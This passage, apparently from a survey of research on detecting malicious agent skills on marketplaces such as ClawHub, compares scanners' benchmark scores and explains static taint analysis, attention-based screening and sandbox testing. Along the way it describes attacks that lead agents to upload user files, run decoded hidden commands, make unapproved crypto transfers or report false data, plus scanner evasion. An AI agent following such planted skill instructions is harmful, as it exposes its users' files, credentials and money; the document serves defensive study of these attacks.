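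A cleverer rule for combining the two verdicts wouldn't help much, because neither verdict contains information about whether a skill's code fits its advertised task. Let *a*(*C*) be the package scanner's verdict on a skill's scripts and *b*(*M*) the filter's verdict on its instructions. Any rule for combining them is a function *f*(*a*(*C*), *b*(*M*)). Suppose two skills contain the same upload script, but one is advertised as a remote backup service and the other as a presentation editor. The scripts are identical, so *a*(*C*) is the same for both. If both sets of instructions read like ordinary guidance, *b*(*M*) is the same too. The function then has to give both skills the same answer, although only the presentation editor is sending files somewhere its user wouldn't expect.

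Adding the borrowed tools to a good skill scanner also helped little. Guo and colleagues started with Sentry or AI-Infra-Guard, added one package scanner and one filter, and reported the best pair for each rule for combining the three tools' results. When any of the three could flag a skill, Sentry's F1 fell from 88.6% to 88.5%. When AI-Infra-Guard and at least one of the other tools had to flag it, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 rose from 85.6% to 85.9%. When all three had to agree, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2–1.6%, which is low enough for a marketplace, but recall fell to about 36%.

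Scanners also disagree about skills on a working marketplace. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Only 468 skills (0.69%) had flags from all three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one. The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, attribute the disagreement to the scanners' different targets. VirusTotal mainly recognises malicious files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, which legitimate skills can also contain.

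ClawHub's automated review classified 206 of those skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206, and SkillSpector had flagged 6.8%. The reviewing model's input included the scanners' results, so these percentages don't measure recall.

### Scoring on real attacks alone

VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9% if the test includes only the 703 real malicious skills. Snyk's rises from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 86.6% to 74.0%. Someone who saw only the results for real malicious skills might choose an antivirus service like VirusTotal to screen skills.

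VirusTotal does well on the real samples because most of them deliver malware through a fake prerequisite. It caught 99.3% of the 609 skills in the malware-delivery category, but only 9.1% of the 33 that steal credentials and 16.7% of the 18 that steal other data. In the rest of the benchmark, which is nearly all generated, it caught only about 230 of 3,241 malicious skills, or 7%.

Guo and colleagues describe VirusTotal and Cisco with a language model as the leaders on real attacks, but Sentry caught more of these attacks than VirusTotal did. Sentry missed only 64 skills in the entire benchmark, so even if all 64 were real attacks, it would have caught 90.9% of the 703 real attacks. Still, VirusTotal, an antivirus service, comes close to the top on real attacks despite being near the bottom of the other ranking.

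Another reason to distrust the 87.9% is that security companies had already exposed many of these attacks, so antivirus companies had time to add the files to their databases before the test. They wouldn't have that time with a new campaign.

The collection also contains many copies, each of which counts as a separate detection. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* removed duplicates, which left 193 of the 703 skills. Its reviewers confirmed 148 of these as malicious and judged the others harmless, risky without bad intent, or too unclear to classify. Duplicates are much less common among the generated samples. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced all 3,944 malicious skills to 3,430 distinct ones, and copies among the real skills probably account for nearly all of the difference.

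Still, real attacks are what users face, so a marketplace under attack from a known campaign should run a scanner that recognises it. But the marketplace should not expect the same recall from that scanner when the attackers change their method.

### What the error rates mean on a marketplace

Half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, but on a marketplace the share is probably 1% or less, so precision is much lower there. If *p* is the share of malicious skills, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

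precision = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At its benchmark rates, Sentry would catch 98 of the malicious skills but also flag 23.4% of the 9,900 harmless ones, about 2,319. Only about 4% of the skills it flagged would be malicious, compared with 80.5% in the benchmark.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 100) | Harmless skills flagged (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are real |
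|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98 | 2,319 | 4% |
| Cisco with a language model | 93 | 3,626 | 2.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 1,535 | 5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 203 | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Most of VirusTotal's alarms would be correct, but 78 malicious skills would stay on the marketplace without a warning. Sentry's false-positive rate would have to fall from 23.4% to about 1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

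Assuming that 1% of skills are malicious is fairly generous. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 skills as malicious, or 0.3% of the total. At that rate, only about one in 80 of Sentry's alarms would be real.

Whether 2,417 alarms are too many depends on who receives them. One reviewer would need about 200 hours to check them at five minutes each, which a company running a marketplace could afford. Guo and colleagues cite a report of more than 500 new skills a day on major platforms. At Sentry's rates, 500 skills would produce about 120 alarms, or ten hours of review a day at the same speed. An individual user is in a much worse position, because people learn to click past a warning that is wrong 24 times out of 25.

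ClawHub's published audits suggest that the example is plausible. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* collected AI-Infra-Guard's reports on 83,473 ClawHub skills and found at least one problem rated high or worse in 28.0% of them. If 1% of the skills were malicious and the scanner caught every one, fewer than 4% of the flagged skills would be malicious. Many of the other warnings may describe real weaknesses in honest skills, but users can't tell from them which skills are attacks. *The Devil Wears Markdown* also found high false-positive rates, between 28% and 82%, on a much smaller test set.

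### How far to trust the figures

A single language model wrote 3,214 of the 3,944 malicious skills (81%). Its style may be easier or harder for scanners to recognise than an attacker's own work, and the benchmark can't show which. GPT-5.4-mini helped to verify the samples and also powered the Cisco and AI-Infra-Guard scanners. That might have favoured these two scanners, especially on prompt injections, where the model's judgement mattered most. Both still did worse than Sentry on prompt injections, so either the advantage was small or Sentry's lead would have been larger without it.

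Some of the labels are wrong. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* reviewed scanners' misses on a sample of 150 generated attacks and found that two of the skills contained nothing malicious. It did not review the skills that scanners flagged, so some of those could be mislabeled too. A labeling error rate of 1–2% would matter for Sentry, whose miss rate is 1.6%, but hardly at all for VirusTotal.

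The labels on the harmless skills are less certain. Guo and colleagues took the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and presumed them harmless because they were popular and had passed the marketplace's screening. Wang and colleagues considered this evidence too weak and left all 4,000 out of the main harmless set in *MaliciousSkillBench*. Any mislabeled skills probably have little effect on Sentry's score. If 40 of the skills were malicious and Sentry flagged all 40, it would still have 897 false alarms. VirusTotal flagged only four of the skills, and all four could be correct detections.

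VirusTotal's low detection rate is also partly due to how the researchers chose the skills. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub scans every published skill with VirusTotal, blocks any flagged as malicious, and repeats the scans daily. Most of the 4,000 skills had therefore probably passed VirusTotal before the test. The benchmark also treats VirusTotal as a collection of antivirus engines, while ClawHub also uses VirusTotal's Code Insight feature, in which a language model reads the whole skill. ClawHub's screening may therefore catch more than 21.6%, though OpenClaw says that the scans will miss some attacks written in natural language.

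Popular skills may not be typical either. They tend to do more, and a scanner can find more to flag in a skill that connects to several services than in one that only formats text. The false-positive rate across a whole marketplace could be lower than in the benchmark, although AI-Infra-Guard's 28.0% on ClawHub doesn't support this.

The scores also depend on the model and version. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same scanners on MalSkillBench with a small model that runs on a local computer. AI-Infra-Guard's recall was 91.1%, slightly higher than before, but its false-positive rate rose from 15.5% to 23.0%, and Cisco's rose from 36.6% to 46.0%. Even Cisco's rules, which use no model, had a recall of 25.7%, compared with the 35.6% that Guo and colleagues measured. Differences of ten points between scanners in the first table may therefore not hold with another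 model or version.

A scanner can give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next, so a marketplace that scans each skill once would block some of them by chance. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on samples from the benchmark with the same model and settings. The verdict changed for 24% of the skills in the generated part and 32% in the real part, but F1 barely moved because the errors roughly balanced out. With Cisco's scanner, the verdict changed for only 6% and 2%.

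Nobody adapted the benchmark's attacks to the scanners, and the model that generated them got no scanner feedback. This is perhaps the biggest difference from real conditions, where attackers can run public scanners on their own skills before uploading them. In published tests, including Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), malicious skills have got past current scanners.

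## How can instructions and code be analysed together before installation?

Checking a skill's code and text separately can't show whether the two fit together, so several research teams have built scanners that analyse both together. These scanners use static analysis, inspecting the files without running them. Zhao and colleagues developed the most direct example, SCS (Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills). It translates a skill's instructions into something close to program code, connects them to the bundled scripts, and follows data from one to the other. In a test on 234 skills, it caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

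### Turning sentences into operations

To analyse a program, software has to know what each step does, what it works on and which earlier results it uses. A sentence like "then upload the file" leaves most of this to the reader. SCS therefore rewrites the instructions using 28 basic operations, such as reading a file, running a script, sending data to an address, installing a package and decoding text. Each rewritten statement has the form

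*v* = *f*(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₖ),

where *f* is one of the operations, each *a* is either a fixed value from the text or the result of an earlier statement, and *v* names the new result. An instruction to read a settings file and send it somewhere becomes two statements, and the second uses the variable that the first produced.

Software splits SKILL.md into steps at its headings, list items and code blocks, and groups neighbouring steps into batches. A language model then translates one batch at a time, using a list of the variables defined so far, each with a short description, so it can match a phrase like "the report" to a variable from an earlier batch. Explanatory steps produce no statements, which should make the model less likely to add operations that aren't in the text.

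SCS then removes stray comments from the model's output and checks that each statement is well formed, uses only the 28 operations, gives each operation the right kind of inputs, and refers only to variables that already exist. If a statement fails, SCS returns it to the model with a description of the error and runs the same checks on the correction.

A translation can pass these checks and still lose the connection between two steps. Suppose one step reads config.json and the next extracts a value from it. The model may write the file's name in the second statement instead of the variable that holds the file's contents. Both statements are valid, but the analysis cannot follow the data from one to the other. A repair stage looks for such cases and replaces the file name with the variable.

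### Joining the text to the scripts

SCS next builds a dependence graph of the translated instructions. Each statement is a node, and an edge connects two statements when one uses the other's result or determines whether the other runs. SCS builds a similar graph of the bundled scripts, covering 341 functions and commands in Python, JavaScript and Shell. When an instruction runs a script, SCS connects the two graphs by linking the file or value in the instruction to the script's input, and the script's output back to the instructions.

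For pptx_skill, the PowerPoint skill with the backup script, the combined graph has a single path from the user's presentation to the server.

### What SCS records about each value

Following data along such paths is taint tracking. SCS gives each variable *v* a state with three parts:

σ(*v*) = ⟨*T*(*v*), *S*(*v*), *C*(*v*)⟩.

- *T* is trust, from 0 to 3: trusted, provisioned (supplied locally), derived from other data, and untrusted. A higher number means less trust.
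- *S* is sensitivity, from 0 to 4: public, internal, system, sensitive and secret.
- *C* is a set of capabilities, which are labels for the security-relevant operations that helped to produce the value. READ, NETWORK and OBFUSCATED are examples.

When two values with states ⟨*t*₁, *s*₁, *c*₁⟩ and ⟨*t*₂, *s*₂, *c*₂⟩ contribute to the same result, the result has the state

⟨max(*t*₁, *t*₂), max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *c*₁ ∪ *c*₂⟩.

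Data made by combining two inputs is as untrustworthy as the less trusted input, as sensitive as the more sensitive one, and carries the labels of both. This rule is cautious, so if a script pastes a password into a page of public text, the whole page counts as secret.

The operation itself also contributes a base state, which SCS combines with the states of the inputs in the same way. These are some of the defaults in the paper's appendix:

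| Operation | Trust of result | Sensitivity of result | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Provisioned (1) | Public (0) | READ |
| Download from an address | Provisioned (1) | Public (0) | NETWORK |
| Read an environment variable | Derived (2) | Internal (1) | ENV |
| Call another tool | Untrusted (3) | Internal (1) | ELEVATE |
| Run a command | Trusted (0) | Public (0) | EXEC |
| Decode text | Trusted (0) | Public (0) | None |

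Transfer rules determine which inputs affect the result. Parsing a data file passes on all three parts of the state, because the output is the same data in another form. When a skill sends data to a server, only the address affects the state of the reply. If an operation has no transfer rule, SCS combines the states of all its inputs. SCS also adjusts the state when it recognises a fixed value, for example by raising the sensitivity of a file from a folder that normally holds login keys.

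SCS repeats these calculations across the graph until no state changes. The process always ends, because a state can only move upwards and there are finitely many levels. SCS then applies fixed rules to find dangerous combinations of a value's state and the operation that receives it. Some rules flag values that are too sensitive or too untrusted for the operation, and others flag values with a suspicious history. For possible attempts to override the agent's safety rules, SCS instead uses a language model to classify the passage as a real attempt or, say, a quotation in a security guide.

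### Two flows worked through

Zhao and colleagues don't print the states that SCS computed for pptx_skill, but the published defaults are enough for an illustration.

1. Reading the presentation gives ⟨1, 0, {READ}⟩.
2. The state stays the same when the instructions pass the file to the script.
3. The script sends the file to a server, an operation with the NETWORK capability.

The data theft rule applies when a value with a sensitivity of at least 3 goes into a network request. The presentation's default sensitivity is 0, so the rule wouldn't apply to its upload. If SCS raised the sensitivity to 3, the state would be ⟨1, 3, {READ}⟩ and the upload would trigger an alarm.

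According to the paper, SCS consistently flagged pptx_skill and reported this path as evidence, so either an adjustment raised the sensitivity or a different rule applied. The script opens the file with a Python function, and the defaults for Python functions are in a separate list, which might explain the result. More generally, a scanner can't determine from a filename whether a presentation is confidential. If it treats every user document as sensitive, it will also flag legitimate online backup services, but otherwise this rule will miss skills like pptx_skill.

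The other flow is a skill that has the agent decode some hidden text and run the result.

1. Reading the encoded text gives ⟨1, 0, {READ}⟩.
2. Decoding has the base state ⟨0, 0, ∅⟩, so the combined state is still ⟨1, 0, {READ}⟩. SCS uses the label OBFUSCATED for data recovered from a hidden encoding, which makes it ⟨1, 0, {READ, OBFUSCATED}⟩.
3. The agent runs the decoded text as a command, an operation with the EXEC capability.

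The covert-execution rule applies because a value labelled OBFUSCATED has reached an operation with EXEC. Decoding has no capability by default, so the label must come from an adjustment here too. The rule doesn't depend on trust or sensitivity. A skill that decoded a logo and saved it as an image wouldn't trigger the rule, because saving a file has the WRITE capability, not EXEC.

### The comparison with other scanners

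Zhao and colleagues took malicious skills from two earlier collections and removed duplicates and dead links, leaving 117. They added 117 harmless skills, including some of the most installed on ClawHub, and checked all 234 by hand. They ran every scanner that uses a language model with five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the averages. SkillFortify and SkillLeakBench use only fixed rules, so they ran each of these once. MASB is the scanning software from Liu, Chen and colleagues' study of malicious skills.

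| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | 80.2% | 95.2% | 86.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 82.0% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| MalSkills | 61.8% | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 62.8% | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| SkillSpector | 63.3% | 88.2% | 73.6% |
| SkillFortify | 57.2% | 91.5% | 70.4% |
| SkillLeakBench | 74.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| MASB | 66.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |

SCS's lead over AI-Infra-Guard comes almost entirely from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with which SCS had an F1 of 86.2% and AI-Infra-Guard 67.0%. Over the other four models, SCS averaged 87.2% and AI-Infra-Guard 86.9%. The test therefore suggests that SCS depends less on a strong model, but not that it is more accurate with one. SCS also used fewer tokens, averaging 13.7 million for the whole test compared with AI-Infra-Guard's 56.9 million.

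The scores imply that SCS flagged about 28 of the 117 harmless skills in an average run, a false-positive rate of 24%. On ClawHub, it flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills, and the rate would be 2.8% even if every flag the team didn't confirm was a false alarm. The gap may exist because the popular skills in the test are unusually easy to mistake for attacks, or because the team used different settings for the ClawHub scan. If 1% of skills are malicious, about one alarm in 26 would be a real attack at a 24% false-positive rate, compared with about one in four at 2.8%.

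The test is less informative about whether analysing text and code together helps. Zhao and colleagues give no separate results for attacks that cross from one to the other. They also didn't test a reduced version of SCS, arguing that each stage needs the previous one's output. But they could have left the two graphs unconnected and counted how many attacks SCS then missed.

The most direct evidence comes from the scanners' results on pptx_skill. SkillFortify and SkillLeakBench classified it as harmless. Cisco's scanner, MalSkills and MASB either missed it or gave different answers with different models. AI-Infra-Guard and SkillSpector detected it, but their reports included some wrong or irrelevant evidence. SCS's report would be more useful to a reviewer who has to confirm an alarm, because it traces the file from the instructions to the server.

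### How far to trust the translation

After the translation, every step except the judgement about override attempts follows fixed rules, so a translation error can carry through to the verdict. To measure these errors, Zhao and colleagues picked one instruction step at random from each of 400 ClawHub skills. Two annotators, who didn't see SCS's output, recorded which operations a correct translation had to include or avoid, which file names or addresses it had to keep, and any results that had to pass between operations. They also marked the steps that should produce no operations.

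A translation counted as correct only if it met every requirement. The five models translated between 92.5% (GPT-5.4) and 94.5% (Qwen3-235B-A22B) of the steps correctly, so there is little sign that the translation needs a particular model.

These figures are for single steps, and an attack may need several. If each step had a 94% chance of being translated correctly and errors were independent, all three steps of a three-step attack would be translated correctly about 83% of the time (0.94³). The true figure for detecting the attack could be higher, because some errors wouldn't break the path. It could also be lower, because the sample came from ordinary skills and an attacker can word instructions to be hard to translate. The models scored at least 99.5% on passing results between operations, but many steps probably had no results to pass on.

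SCS also can't trace unsupported operations. A call to an unrecognised library, or a script in a language other than the three it handles, leaves a gap in the graph. Developers can add new operations without redesigning the system, but only after someone notices the gap.

Values that are set only at run time are harder to analyse. A script may build a file path while it runs or receive an address from a server, and neither will be in the files that SCS reads. SCS may also miss a password stored in a file called notes.txt, although it can recognise the standard location of a login key.

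The agent may not follow the text exactly either. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands documented in skills with those that an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 issued. In one run over 40 skills, only 3 of the agent's 93 commands matched the documentation word for word. Another 56 were reworked versions, for example with an extra check or an added option, and 34 were of a kind that the documentation didn't contain. Rewording alone shouldn't affect SCS much, since it analyses operations rather than exact commands. But as the 34 commands show, an agent can also add operations, and these won't be in the graph. The paper warns against concluding from this that static analysis is blind.

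### Letting a model give the verdict

*MalSkills* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes an attack spread over three files, each of which could belong to a legitimate troubleshooting tool. The skill is presented as help with server problems, and its SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic information. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and supplies an upload address, and a script sends everything there.

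MalSkills uses 2,665 pattern-matching rules and a language model to find security-sensitive operations in all the files. It then builds a graph that connects each operation to the files, addresses and data involved. This is quite similar to SCS, although MalSkills doesn't translate the instructions into a program. The two differ more in how they reach a verdict. MalSkills compares the graph with known attack patterns, then gives a summary of the relevant parts to a language model, which makes the final decision.

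In the team's own test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills had 95% precision, 92% recall and an F1 of 93%. The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the language model's final judgement, F1 fell to 71% and the number of harmless skills flagged rose from 5 to 49. Without the fixed attack patterns, the results didn't change, though the patterns may still save money in a large scan by reducing how often the system uses the model.

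A system that relies so much on a model's judgement should be sensitive to the choice of model, and MalSkills is. Its F1 was 93% with GPT-5.3-Codex and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three other models in between. Zhao and colleagues didn't use GPT-5.3-Codex, which partly explains the lower average of 74.2% in their test. Both teams did use Sonnet 4.6:

| MalSkills with Sonnet 4.6 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless skills flagged |
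|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test by Wang and colleagues | 83% | 70% | 76% | 14% |
| Test by Zhao and colleagues | 56.9% | 98.3% | 72.1% | 74% |

The F1 scores are close, but MalSkills missed almost a third of the attacks in one test and flagged three-quarters of the harmless skills in the other. Harder samples can't explain much of this difference, because Zhao and colleagues took many of their skills from Wang's collection. The two teams probably ran different versions or settings, or differed on when a suspicious skill counts as malicious. Each team was also comparing its own system with rivals, so neither result is neutral. Cisco's scanner shows a similar gap, with an F1 of 88% in Wang's test and an average of 73.8% in Zhao's.

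Like SCS, MalSkills had a far lower false-alarm rate in a large scan than in a small test. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 of those as malicious. The other 220 were 0.15% of all skills scanned, whereas MalSkills flagged 5% of the harmless skills in the team's small test. The scan provides no count of missed attacks. In the small test, MalSkills missed some malicious skills whose documentation sends users to outside downloads. This gap is worrying because most of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected use fake prerequisites.

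### Looking for missing safeguards

Like SCS, *Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the translation and fixed rules for the verdict. SCS assumes that the skill's author may be the attacker, whereas Semia assumes that the attacker is an outsider who plants text in an email or web page that an honest skill will read. Semia tries to determine whether such text can lead to a serious action, such as running a command or making a payment, without anyone's approval.

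One example is clawnads, a skill that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet. Its instructions require approval for payments to outside wallets but let transfers between agents go through instantly. Someone could send the agent a message asking for a transfer to "my agent account", and the agent might pay without asking its user. VirusTotal reported nothing wrong with the skill. When a language model reviewed the skill directly, it detected the missing approval requirement on one run and missed it on the next.

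Semia uses a language model to represent a skill as a list of facts about its actions, the data that passes between them, the secrets they use and the approvals they require. It checks that the facts are well formed and fit together, then turns them back into plain English and measures how much of the original text this version covers. If the coverage is too low, the model tries again, for up to five rounds in total. Semia then applies eleven fixed rules to find problems in the facts.

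SCS has no equivalent of this back-translation, which is a good way to detect clauses that the model left out. Back-translation is probably less useful for detecting clauses that the model included but misunderstood, because it measures coverage rather than meaning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial wording can still cause the model to drop facts without the checks detecting the omission.

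On 541 skills, Semia had 84.5% precision, 97.7% recall and an F1 of 90.6%. This result is not directly comparable with SCS's lower score, because the two measure different things. Two of the paper's authors labelled 301 of the skills as risky, and 278 of those had no human approval step before a serious action. Only two were labelled for obfuscation. Most of the 301 were therefore written in good faith but have a weakness, so the score is little evidence of how well Semia would detect a malicious author's skill. The rule about human approval also caused 46 of the 54 false alarms, mostly on skills that take minor actions such as adding a calendar event.

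Semia provides the best evidence that translating skills before judging them is worth the effort. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the skills and judged them directly, its F1 was 70.7%. When it translated them once and a fixed set of rules classified them, F1 rose to 86.6%, and repeated correction brought it to 90.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the labels use the same eleven categories. Even so, direct judgement did worse than flagging every skill, which would have scored 71.5%.

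Some of Semia's findings depend on comparing text with code. One skill for making shell commands safer was documented as running no commands itself, but it came with installation scripts that changed files on the user's computer. Semia's rules flag this kind of contradiction between a skill's documentation and its code. The flaw was one of 17 serious ones that the maintainers of OpenClaw's registry confirmed, and neither VirusTotal nor the marketplace's own scanner had flagged any of them.

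The translating model is itself open to attack because it reads text that an attacker may have written. The open-source version of the tool, RiemaLabs' *semia audit* (2026), lets an agent extract the facts but accepts only those that pass its checks and have supporting evidence. A copy of the tool's instructions on SkillsMP, a skill directory, tells the agent to treat the whole skill as hostile. When the tool runs on its own, it places the skill's text between two markers that contain a random code for that run, so an attacker would have to guess the code to fake the closing marker.

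The instructions also recommend giving the translation to a separate agent that can read the audit's folder and write one file but can't run commands. An injection could then spoil the audit but do little else. SCS has the same vulnerability, and its checks would reject a malformed statement but might accept a well-formed one that described an upload as something harmless.

### Reading only the passages that draw attention

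Translating a whole skill with Semia takes a few minutes and usually costs less than one dollar. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes a much cheaper method, Locate-and-Judge, in which a small model chooses a few passages and a larger one judges them.

As a language model processes a text, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the next step. These weights are called attention. The researchers reason that an injection can work only if the model pays attention to it, so the passages with the most attention are the ones to check. They split SKILL.md into paragraphs, list items and code blocks, and have a model with half a billion parameters read it along with a prompt about understanding its operational instructions. For each token *i* in the skill, they average the attention it receives from the tokens at the end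 of the prompt, over the model's last four layers, to get *A*ᵢ. The score of a passage *s* is the sum over its tokens:

score(*s*) = Σ *A*ᵢ, for all *i* in *s*.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judges the five passages with the highest scores, and the skill gets a flag if any of them looks malicious enough.

In the laboratory, with a slightly different scoring formula, the five passages with the highest attention scores included the injected one in 18 of 21 malicious skills. A simple keyword search did equally well. From those five passages, the judge recognised only 11 of the 21 attacks, with no false alarms among 120 harmless skills. It recognised 12 when given ten passages and 10 when given every passage. The attention scores therefore reduced how much the judge had to read without reducing the number of attacks it recognised.

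Scanning 134,934 skills from three marketplaces cost about $34. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills, including some that only a comparison scan of the full text had found. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as tools for security testing or attack, and judged 27 to be false alarms. They couldn't agree on the remaining 121. The paper's precision of 83% leaves out both the testing tools and the disputed skills. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would be 47%.

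Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the same judge found 81 when it read each skill in full. The advantage was largest for attacks hidden in otherwise useful skills, where Locate-and-Judge found 68 of 82 and reading in full found 37. A long, mostly harmless document seems to make the judge miss attacks. But the 131 include only attacks that at least one of the two methods found, so 109 of 131 doesn't estimate recall for the whole marketplace.

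The paper also reports recall of only 20% for SkillSpector and 15% for Cisco's scanner, whereas Zhao and colleagues report averages of 88.2% and 89.7%. It describes both as keyword scanners, so the researchers may have run them without a language model. Their sample had only 65 malicious skills, drawn from those their own methods had flagged.

Of the 22 malicious skills that Locate-and-Judge missed, 13 had an encoded installation command on a single line that the software failed to separate from the surrounding text. Reading those few lines in full would fix this with fairly little extra work. The more basic limit is that the method doesn't target scripts outside SKILL.md. In pptx_skill, it could select the backup step and the judge could still find nothing wrong, because the upload is in the script. Locate-and-Judge is therefore better suited to choosing which skills deserve a full analysis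 than to replacing that analysis.

### Attacks spread over several skills

An attacker could also divide an attack between skills, for example by publishing one that collects private data and another that sends reports to an outside address. Scanners that examine each skill separately could approve both. The combination may be dangerous even if honest developers wrote the two skills independently. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) presents KnotScryer, a tool that looks for such combinations. It uses each skill's metadata, instructions and scripts to summarise what the skill can receive, produce and affect. It also records whether each output is visible to the agent or saved in the shared workspace, because the agent can only pass data to another skill if it can access that data.

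## What does running a skill in a sandbox reveal?

Static analysis has trouble with values that a skill sets only at run time, and it can't examine a program that the skill hasn't downloaded yet. Dynamic analysis avoids both problems by having an agent use the skill in a sandbox and recording what happens. In their main tests on a mix of malicious and harmless skills, four systems that do this caught 85–97% of the malicious ones and flagged 2–8% of the harmless ones. Most scanners that only read the files have a much higher false-positive rate. But a run shows only what happened that time, so it can miss a payload that waits for a certain file or request.

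### Why execution exposes a hidden payload

An encoded payload has to be decoded at some point, because the computer needs the real address to contact a server and the real instructions to run a program. Ordinary malware often carries encrypted code too and decrypts it at run time to execute it, as *Precise system-wide concatic malware unpacking* (2019) explains. An analyst who watches it run doesn't need to break the encryption.

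One malicious skill described earlier had an encoded command in its setup instructions. In a sandbox, that command would produce a network connection, a new file and a new process, whatever encoding the attacker used.

Sandboxing works best for payloads that act on the computer. The skill that tells an agent to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero would leave an ordinary record of files, processes and connections. To catch it, a sandbox would also have to check the agent's answer and have a way to detect that zero is wrong.

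### Recording the steps the agent skips

Running a malicious skill in a sandbox can still do harm if the sandbox has real credentials or an open network connection. *The Devil Wears Markdown*, by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, presents a three-layer system that reduces this risk by telling the agent to write down dangerous steps instead of carrying them out.

The static layer applies 58,674 rules, most of them written for malware in general rather than for skills. Each match has a low, medium or high severity, and the system treats it only as a lead.

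In the dynamic layer, Claude Opus 4.8 works with the skill for up to five minutes in an isolated container. The agent is instructed to distrust everything in the skill, make harmless dummy inputs, and try safe steps such as tests and dry runs. If a step would use real credentials, send data out or run unknown remote code, the agent skips it and records the command and the reason. Monitoring software separately records system calls, network traffic and file changes.

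Fixed rules then separate what happened from what the agent wrote. For example, if the agent reports that it refused to send any passwords, that is poor evidence that the skill asked for them, because the agent may only be describing its own precautions. If the software can trace the request to SKILL.md or another of the skill's files, the refusal becomes evidence of a dangerous instruction, even though the agent did not carry it out.

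The last layer is a group of model agents. A planner assigns questions to worker agents, which examine the evidence and look up known attacks. An evaluator compares their findings with the skill's stated purpose and gives a verdict with citations. If three rounds don't settle the case, it goes to a person, though this never happened in the test.

### How the sandbox score works

The dynamic layer summarises its evidence as a score from 0 to 100. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The system multiplies this by a factor for the quality of the evidence and, in some cases, applies a limit. These are the main factors:

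| Evidence | Multiplier | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A statement with no concrete source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
| An instruction traced to the skill but not carried out | 0.70 | None |
| A dangerous step traced to the skill and blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| Behaviour observed during the run | 1.00 | None |
| Observed behaviour that several records confirm | 1.15 | None |

The results are the effective scores *e*ᵢ, which can't exceed 100. With *e*ₖ as the largest of them, the overall score is

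*S* = min(100, *e*ₖ + 0.1 · Σ *e*ᵢ + *B*), where the sum covers all *i* ≠ *k*.

The bonus *B* is 0, 5, 10 or 15, depending on how many independent groups of evidence support the finding. It doesn't apply if the sandbox has directly observed malicious behaviour.

Suppose the agent blocks an instruction to upload the user's login key, which has high severity. That pattern scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. The skill also contains a medium-severity instruction that the agent didn't carry out, which scores 70 × 0.70 = 49. If the bonus is 5, then

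*S* = 85 + 0.1 × 49 + 5 = 94.9.

The threshold for a malicious skill is 35, so the blocked upload alone would have been enough. The other instruction alone would also have been enough, which is fairly strict given that it never ran. Every pattern except the strongest counts at a tenth of its value, which keeps many minor oddities from adding up to a very high score. The score isn't a probability, and Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test how much their results depend on the particular numbers.

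The evaluator can classify a skill as malicious despite a low score, because it reaches its own conclusion. The research-lookup skill scored 27.5. Its installation guide has a command that downloads and runs a vendor's installer, and its script sends an API key to the service it uses. The final report labeled the installation command benign in one finding and remote code execution in another, then classified the skill as malicious with a risk score of 92.

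### What the sandbox record added

The researchers tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they had kept apart during development. They also gave the same group of model agents different combinations of evidence, with these results:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 | 70% |
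| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 50% |
| Content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 85% |
| Content, static findings and sandbox record | 68 | 5 | 89% |

Adding the static findings made the agents flag far fewer skills as malicious. Precision rose from 72% to 90%, but recall fell from 68% to 35%, and F1 also fell. The paper doesn't establish why, but the rules are probably part of the reason, since they search mainly for ordinary malware and many malicious skills consist of plausible prose. One large collection of malware rules, run by itself, produced an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. The agents may have treated the lack of a specific, severe match as a sign that a skill was safe.

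Combined with the sandbox record, the same findings helped catch five more attacks without adding a false alarm. But five skills is a small difference, and the team ran each configuration only once.
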